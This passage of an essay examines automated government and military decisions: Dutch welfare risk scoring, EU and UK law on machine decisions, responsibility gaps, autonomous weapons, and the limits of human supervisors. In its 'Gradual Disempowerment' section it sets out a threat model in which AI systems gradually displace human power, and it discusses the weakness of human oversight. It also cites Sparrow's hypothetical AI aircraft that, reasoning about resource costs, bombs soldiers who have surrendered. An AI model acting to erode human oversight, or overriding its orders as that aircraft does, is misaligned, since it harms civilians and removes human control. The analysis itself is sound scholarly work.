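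The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare allowance, many of them as suspected fraudsters. The state paid the allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare fees themselves. For years the authority read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €9,000 and was €200 short on her own share could therefore owe the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019.

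The authority first used computers to process claims, and from 2013 also to decide which claims looked suspicious. Amnesty International describes the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A model that learned from past cases gave applications a risk score, and an official checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The official knew that an application had scored highly but not why. The authority could suspend payments while it investigated, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer.

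The model flagged a family without any explanation, an official who did not know why the family had been flagged asked for documents, and under the rule a small gap in those documents left the family with a ruinous debt. Each step could look defensible on its own, and nobody had decided that the family deserved to lose everything. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

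This system was more autonomous than Robodebt, since no person had set the weight of each factor. Its autonomy affected who came under suspicion and made discrimination harder to see, but it didn't determine the size of the debts. The rule that set them would also have ruined families chosen by lottery. Many parents came under suspicion without the model being involved, because investigators suspected their childcare agency and stopped the allowance for all of its clients. The Dutch parliament had also been demanding tougher action against fraud. Most of the harm came from a harsh rule and the courts' failure to correct it.

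### Where the law stops automation

European law sets a stopping point for automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The idea goes back to a 1978 French law. One exception allows a country to authorise such decisions by law if it also protects the people affected.

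Germany limits machine decisions in a way that Weizenbaum might have found reasonable. Since 2017, its administrative procedure law has allowed a machine to issue an official decision by itself if another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A computer may calculate a tax bill, but it may not decide whether the taxpayer's hardship is severe enough for the bill to be waived.

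If a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by a computer, an agency could try to avoid it by having an official sign whatever the computer produces. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, makes this harder. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank couldn't have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score.

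The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This was the first time it had interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, says the court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score. But "strongly" is another vague word, and an agency can always claim that its staff also consider other things.

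The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as welfare and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, they would probably not cover another system like Robodebt, which only carried out rules written by people, because the Act excludes such software. Article 22 of the GDPR would protect people better, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

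Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most decisions that significantly affect people by machine, provided they tell the person and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene. The Act still generally restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The law has moved in both directions, since the EU's Court of Justice had tightened the same rule two years earlier. Opponents of automation can call the British change a step down the slope, but the arguments for it were about growth and efficiency.

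### When a human signature makes things worse

Green collected 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define "meaningful" precisely.

He finds two flaws. The first is that people are bad at this kind of oversight. Experiments show that they often follow wrong advice and override good advice. The second follows from the first. If a human check doesn't work, requiring one gives everybody a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise have defended.

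In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing. The court knew that such programs could be inaccurate and biased, and it relied on judges' discretion to deal with that. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since there is no reason to use the score if it may not change the sentence, and it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

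Agencies can also describe the same program in two ways. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support a job seeker gets. When critics objected, it said the algorithm only gave a second opinion, which its staff would review.

Green would therefore require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. He thinks officials who constantly have to override an algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

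This might well have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to state publicly how averaging complied with the law, and averaging was unlawful. It is less clear that it would have helped Dutch parents, because politicians wanted strict enforcement and might have approved a strict system. A published list of risk factors would at least have revealed that citizenship was one of them.

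His criticism of oversight applies to officials who approve or reject a machine's output. The Australian officials who used to ask employers for payslips, by contrast, gathered evidence that didn't come from the computer. The scheme became far more dangerous once the department stopped doing that. As with military targets, a law could require officials to gather such evidence, and it is easier to check whether they did than whether a review was meaningful.

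### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a computer-generated woman in traditional dress, as his minister for public procurement. He said Diella would award all public tenders and free them of corruption. The role he described seems to be the outcome that slippery-slope arguments warn about, with a machine in the cabinet making binding decisions about public money.

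There is little sign that Diella decides anything. It began as a virtual assistant that helped people find documents on a government website. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* says the state will not delegate procurement to it exclusively. The Media and Information Agency's undated announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, quotes the economy minister describing the use of AI in procurement as a goal for "autumn of next year". By November 2026 the government had used a video of Diella to present a new model of centralised purchasing, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama had also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. None of these accounts identifies a contract that Diella awarded.

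Critics think the avatar distracts from the people behind it. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for embezzlement. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays an investigative journalism network's report that the agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. These are allegations, but they point to a weakness in Rama's claim that software can't be corrupt, because whoever writes the tender criteria or controls the software can still take a bribe.

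### Gradual disempowerment

A state could also come to depend on machines without appointing one to any office. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the strongest version of the slippery-slope argument about machine government, because they explain what would drive each step. They start from the premise that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps even more because governments need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials can use discretion when they apply a law. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces.

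If AI systems did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI profits. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. If AI systems also did the policing and the paperwork, few people would be left who could refuse an order. Each replacement would look sensible at the time because it would cut costs or petty corruption, and a country that held back would fear falling behind its rivals. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

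Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can't be relied on to correct failing ones, because a repair in one place can do damage in another. Suppose people lose their wages and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state's payments. This works only if the government stays benevolent, and it would have one less reason to be, because it would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes. They think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence and even in extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

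*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay in reply, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to the people who own them. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies are few enough to coordinate. If their AI systems were truthful and did what these leaders wanted, the systems would warn them before they lost control. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group ends up with all the power. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but ordinary citizens would have no say in either case.

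The essay also questions whether it is bad to hand decisions to AI at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and a machine that reliably pursued their interests might govern them better. Weizenbaum would reject this outright. Kulveit and colleagues worry, more practically, about what citizens could do if the machine stopped pursuing their interests.

Finally, the essay suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. Feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 to recent screenwriters' strikes over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions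 differ.

The two welfare scandals partly support Jedlička. Claimants sued, journalists and lawyers took up their cases, and one government fell. But the Australian government kept its scheme running for about three years after criticism became intense, despite a free press and independent courts. The response also depended on people whom Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace. Jedlička himself concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, so resistance makes the outcome less certain but not unlikely.

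The early stages of the mechanism remain mostly a forecast, since governments still depend heavily on taxing wages. Both scandals hit people with little money and little influence over the state, as the theory predicts, but officials treated poor claimants harshly long before they had computers.

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Green's findings suggest that the oversight would be weak even as a stopgap. Refusing driverless cars would do even less. It would preserve the jobs of professional drivers, and so some of the tax revenue that makes the state need them, but every other employer, and the state itself, would still have the same reasons to replace people.

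## Who answers when a machine decided

The parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued could reasonably want punishment for whoever was at fault, compensation, an explanation, and an end to the rule that ruined them. People call all of these accountability, but the parents could get one without the others.

Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong and had no good excuse. Legal liability is the law's decision about who must pay or face punishment, and it doesn't always require fault. The duty to explain means telling the people affected why it happened. The duty to put right means undoing the harm as far as possible and preventing a repeat. Suppose a car's brakes fail because a careful factory still produces one cracked part in a million. The manufacturer usually has to compensate the victims, explain the failure and recall similar cars, even though nobody is to blame.

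Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, split the duty to explain into a private and a public one, and add the duty to make sure beforehand that a system will do no harm. When critics of autonomous weapons say that nobody could answer for what the weapons do, they usually mean that nobody could fairly be blamed for it.

### The responsibility gap

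The argument that machines create harms without a culprit comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The instructions pass it from the manufacturer to the user. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
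3. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict or control what it will do.
4. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can't simply remove such errors, because the system learns by trying things out. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't help the executive work out who answers for the one that failed him. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

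Premise 3 is the weakest. A manufacturer that can't predict a particular error can still decide whether to sell the machine, where it may operate and whether it may keep learning after the sale. Makers of driverless cars generally release their software in tested versions and don't let each car teach itself on the road. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning. He also accepts that some accidents have never been anyone's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. He worries that such cases will become common. By 2023 he was emphasizing corporate power more than unpredictability, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

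In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the gap to argue against any use of autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

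Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's decision. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that really makes its own choices can make ones they neither intended nor foresaw, much as grown children can. A commander might answer for a stray artillery shell, but punishing one for a choice that the orders didn't determine would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and if its suffering mattered morally, sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put someone at risk. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to take the blame.

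He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Without that, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why.

Sparrow's objection is narrower than it seems, because it concerns future machines with something like beliefs and values. He says that weapons which merely pursue a target on their own raise no new ethical question. A drone trained to recognise propane tanks has nothing close to beliefs or values, so whoever sent it can answer for it. His argument therefore gives little reason to stop at the weapons armies have now.

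Sparrow also makes a slippery-slope argument. He accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon the requirement because faster combat and vulnerable radio links will favour whichever drops it first.

### How much risk is acceptable, and for whom

Simpson and Müller (2015) begin their reply, *Just War and Robots' Killings*, with the child soldiers. They point out that nobody has trouble saying who is responsible for the killings by children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants are responsible because they gave the children weapons and led them into massacres. Handing a dangerous task to a child or a machine that isn't competent to do it is negligent.

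Simpson and Müller ask how we assign responsibility for a bridge. Engineers build it to withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods, an official checks their work, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, somebody is at fault. If the worst flood in 300 years sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". For some products, only statistics can show whether they meet it. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets that level. The company might owe that patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

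On this view, a weapon could be permissible even if it attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller take seriously the obvious objection that civilians near the fighting never agreed to the risk, while the army using the weapon keeps its own soldiers safe. To show when shifting risk is unfair, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add policies G and H to it. In the example, everyone in a population of 20 million starts with the same risk of death.

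| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Everyone, 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | Everyone, 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people, 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million, 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people, none; the other 10 million, 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone, 1 in 2 million | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but makes a million people five times more likely to die for the sake of the rest. G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like G, since one side's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less than they do from human soldiers. They would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, allowing only those that put civilians at less risk than an all-human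 army does, and at as little risk as the technology permits.

This improves the argument by moving it from blame to evidence, but an average can hide a policy like F. Simpson and Müller suggest weapons that would attack only pick-up trucks with a machine gun mounted on the back. These might make most civilians in an area safer but put farmers who carry irrigation pipes in more danger than any soldier would, because the weapons could mistake the pipes for guns. Those farmers could object just as the unlucky million can.

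Another problem is that the regulator who approves a weapon works for the army that will fire it at other people, whereas a bridge inspector works for the people who will drive over the bridge. Simpson and Müller want international bodies to hold badly run states to account, and they concede that making war safer for one side may lead to more wars. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class Simpson and Müller as "deflationists", who, they argue, underestimate how much AI disrupts blame and neglect the other kinds of responsibility.

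### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the problem is that so many people are responsible. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener concludes that people owe an answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault.

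If the lorry drives itself, he thinks many people might meet both conditions, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers and the designers of the warning signals. Their duty differs from strict liability in law, under which someone may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were. Under this duty, someone who was careful can say so and escape blame, but still owes the family an answer.

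This closes the gap only for the duty to explain. Critics like Sparrow want someone who can be blamed, and Kiener's lorry driver can't be. Having many people who owe an answer may not help the family much either, if each can truthfully say they did a small job properly. Kiener accepts that this abundance of answerable people is hard to deal with in practice.

Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Unlike the tracing condition for meaningful human control, this doesn't require the person to understand the weapon. Victims would know whom to hold responsible, and a general who knew that a trial might follow would have a reason to ask hard questions before signing. But if the general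 asked them all and the weapon still bombed the wrong people, agreeing to take the blame would not make the general guilty.

### How much of the decision was the person's

Armies and agencies usually avoid these puzzles by pointing to a person who approved the decision. The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much that person contributed. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The person's share of responsibility is

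Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its estimate of how likely each possible situation is, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The bottom of the fraction is the uncertainty about Z before any of these machine values are known, and the top is the uncertainty that remains once they all are. The model assumes that only the person can account for the remainder. The result runs from 0, where the machine's output fully determines the action, to 1, where knowing that output doesn't help to predict the action.

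As an example, suppose a machine proposes firing in half of all cases and holding fire in the other half, and an officer follows its proposal 99% of the time. Before the proposal is known, both actions are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. Afterwards the remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08

The officer approves every action, but her share is 0.08. If she followed the machine 90% of the time, it would be 0.47.

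Douer and Meyer also modeled a weapon that distinguishes targets from other objects and a person who uses its output rationally, and calculated the person's share of responsibility. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. If time doesn't matter, the share is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only veto it. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

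The formula measures influence, which is only one part of blame. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. So would an officer whose machine proposed firing every time and who approved 99% of those proposals, because a proposal that never varies carries no information. A low score can also mean that a sensible person is relying on an excellent machine. Because the score is an average, it could be low even for someone whose one refusal in 100 saved an airliner. The measure is most useful for checking official claims. If an agency says that its staff make the decisions but their share turns out to be 0.08, the agency should explain the discrepancy.

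### The human who takes the blame

Someone with little influence over a decision can still be blamed for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, quotes her. A column in The Observer applies the term to the safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

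The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, according to Smart Cities Dive, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With the car's emergency braking disabled, Uber was relying on the safety driver, who was watching a video on her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

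In its *Highway Accident Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US accident investigator, named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, but the driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

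The safety driver in Tempe fits Elish's description only in part. She had a brake pedal and would probably have prevented the death if she had done her one job. But Uber had chosen to make her the only safeguard, and hers was the only criminal case. Several people and organisations had plainly made mistakes, so there was no responsibility gap, but most of the blame fell on the person with the least power over how the system worked.

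The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, did not know what they were supposed to supervise. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew fought a system they had never heard of, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and pointed to an existing procedure for dealing with it. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor that MCAS controlled but could not regain control of the aircraft, and another 157 people died.

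Some early commentators blamed the pilots. By Matthias's test that was unfair, because Boeing had never given them control of MCAS through the manual, so responsibility stayed with Boeing. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the regulator. The only employee to stand trial was acquitted in 2022, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the government's request.

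MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn, so autonomy can't explain why no individual was convicted. The more likely reason is the "problem of many hands", which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. When hundreds of people each make a small part of a decision, it is hard to prove that any one of them committed a crime.

### What cars, armies and governments offer the victims

Over the past century, people have built transport institutions that don't depend on finding a culprit. Regulators license drivers, pilots and vehicles, and can take those licences away. Compulsory insurance pays victims. Independent investigators find out what happened to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame, but they usually have to persuade others to act. After Tempe, the NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to require safety assessments from companies that test automated cars. The regulator answered by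 letter (NHTSA, 2020), but the NTSB had no power to make it comply.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest towards naming in advance who is responsible. A car may legally drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light, but must take over if the car gives proper warning. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and withholding safety information is a crime for which its managers may also be liable. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer compensates the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

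The Act is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, but it would not have helped the driver in Tempe, because it protects only people in authorised cars. Safety drivers in test cars remain responsible.

In war, the nearest equivalent is command responsibility. Commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander committed a crime by launching the weapon. That is easy if the commander meant to kill civilians. But courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and a commander who trusted a weapon with good test results would probably be neither reckless nor guilty.

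States are also responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, even when no individual is guilty. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. China could press for those payments, but a farmer whose family dies in a drone strike can rarely sue a foreign state and usually depends on its goodwill.

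Someone who loses a benefit is better placed, because an appeal can reverse the decision, and a court can strike it down as unlawful, without proof that a particular official was at fault. Courts can also demand reasons, which makes an unexplained score hard to defend. But the claimant has to know that the decision can be challenged and have the time and money to do it, which is why Robodebt lasted as long as it did.

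| | Transport | War | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | Drivers, companies and managers can be prosecuted | Commanders can be, if they intended or should have prevented a crime | Officials seldom are; ministers may resign |
| Liability | An insurer or company pays | The state is liable, but victims can rarely sue | The agency can be made to pay |
| Explanation | Independent and usually public | By the armed forces, often in secret | Reasons, which a court can demand |
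| Putting right | Recalls and suspended permits | Payments, mostly at the state's discretion | The decision can be reversed |

### Which gaps the law can close

Liability is the easiest gap to close, because a law only has to specify who pays. Nothing about the technology prevents governments from passing such a law for autonomous weapons. A state could promise to compensate every civilian its autonomous weapons harm, regardless of fault, and let foreign victims bring claims before an independent body. This would give armies a financial reason to test their weapons properly, but they have not offered it.

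The law can close much of the gap in explanation by requiring records of what machines do and giving outsiders access to those records. It can also keep opaque models out of decisions where people are entitled to reasons, since it can't make those models produce reasons that a person would understand. A court can restore a benefit but can't undo a death, so whether things can be put right depends mostly on what the machine decided.

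Blame is harder to assign. Legislators can create duties, such as testing a weapon or telling pilots about new software, so that anyone who neglects them is at fault. That would deal with most real cases, including Tempe and the 737 MAX. It would not cover cases in which everyone did what they should and the machine still killed the wrong person. Punishing someone in those cases would be the injustice that Sparrow warns about.

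If no one can be blamed for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, that is a reason to prohibit them only if war requires someone to blame for every wrongful death. Wars between human soldiers don't meet that standard. After American pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, only one officer went before a court martial, and it acquitted him. Sparrow can reply that such failures are exceptions, whereas a weapon that makes its own choices would produce them by design. That is a reason to find out how often they would happen before deploying the weapon, but armies are unlikely to publish the figures.

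Dombrovszki was therefore right that people are harder on weapons than on cars when nobody is to blame. But they have a reason beyond prejudice, since a pedestrian hit by a driverless car can expect an insurer, an investigator and often a named company, while a civilian hit by an autonomous weapon can't. If armies offered something similar, this objection to the weapons would be much weaker. Opponents of delegation may find that uncomfortable, because good liability rules remove a reason to stop delegating. Britain, for example, wrote its Act both to protect the public and to get driverless cars onto the road.

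## What a human supervisor can notice and correct

Insurers and investigators start work after somebody has been hurt. To prevent harm, companies, armies and agencies usually promise that a person will watch the machine and step in if it goes wrong. That person has to notice the error, understand it and act in time. This is harder than it sounds, and may get harder as the machine improves.

### Why better machines get worse supervisors

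In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Skills fade when people don't use them. A former manual operator who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may be a beginner again when a breakdown calls for an expert. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over in seconds can't. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, supervised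 automation may look safer in its early years than it will once those people retire.

Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. A fault may also go unnoticed because the machine compensates for it until it no longer can.

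A plant has a computer because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". Her description fits an officer who approves targets that software has picked out of a mass of intelligence. It fits a safety driver in a self-driving car less well, because the driver can see that someone is crossing the road.

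Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. If a failure would be too fast for people to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Airlines send their pilots to simulators, but nobody does this for the owners of cars that steer themselves. The most reliable machines may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure how much worse supervisors become.

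People can still be useful in ways that a vigilance test doesn't measure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that engineers treat the variability of human work as a liability, although few of their procedures and machines would work without it. Someone who would miss a rare error in a long list may be the only person able to help when a driverless taxi encounters something its designers didn't anticipate.

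### The time to step in

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand a machine's mistake only long after it mattered. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

If a driver needs five seconds to take over after an alarm, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 150 metres in that time. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres, so the car stops 214 metres from where the alarm sounded. A driver who was already watching the road and reacted in 1.5 seconds would stop in about 109 metres.

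Many drivers need longer than five seconds to resume control. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The UN rule for level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away, gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres in that time. It can give this much warning of a motorway exit on its map, but not of a tyre lying 100 metres ahead, so it has to deal with the tyre itself. The driver of a level 3 car is therefore a backup only for problems that develop slowly.

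Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to a nervous disorder in which the patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient can't stand up. In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Neither the factory nor Robodebt required anyone to decide within seconds, but the critics who had noticed the problem with Robodebt by the end of 2016 had no power to switch the scheme off.

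### Whether people follow bad advice

Even when a person has time to decide, automation bias may lead them to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden military aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. Participants then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people overconfident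 in it.

These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure automation bias directly. The survey also provides little evidence about experts, because its estimate for people with the most background is based on only the 25 respondents who got both quiz questions about AI right.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts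 that 8.3% of the cadets and 18.2% of the survey group would follow it.

The cadets may have done better because their training covers military AI and its limits. But they were volunteers from one academy, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used such tools. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, though the statistical model adjusts for this. The experiment didn't test whether people miss things when the machine gives no warning.

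Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate algorithm aversion, because it seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected good advice. Four of the nine versions of the task used an AI, so 702 people with five easy rounds each would produce about 1,560 AI trials in total, close to the 1,592 the paper counts.

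Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

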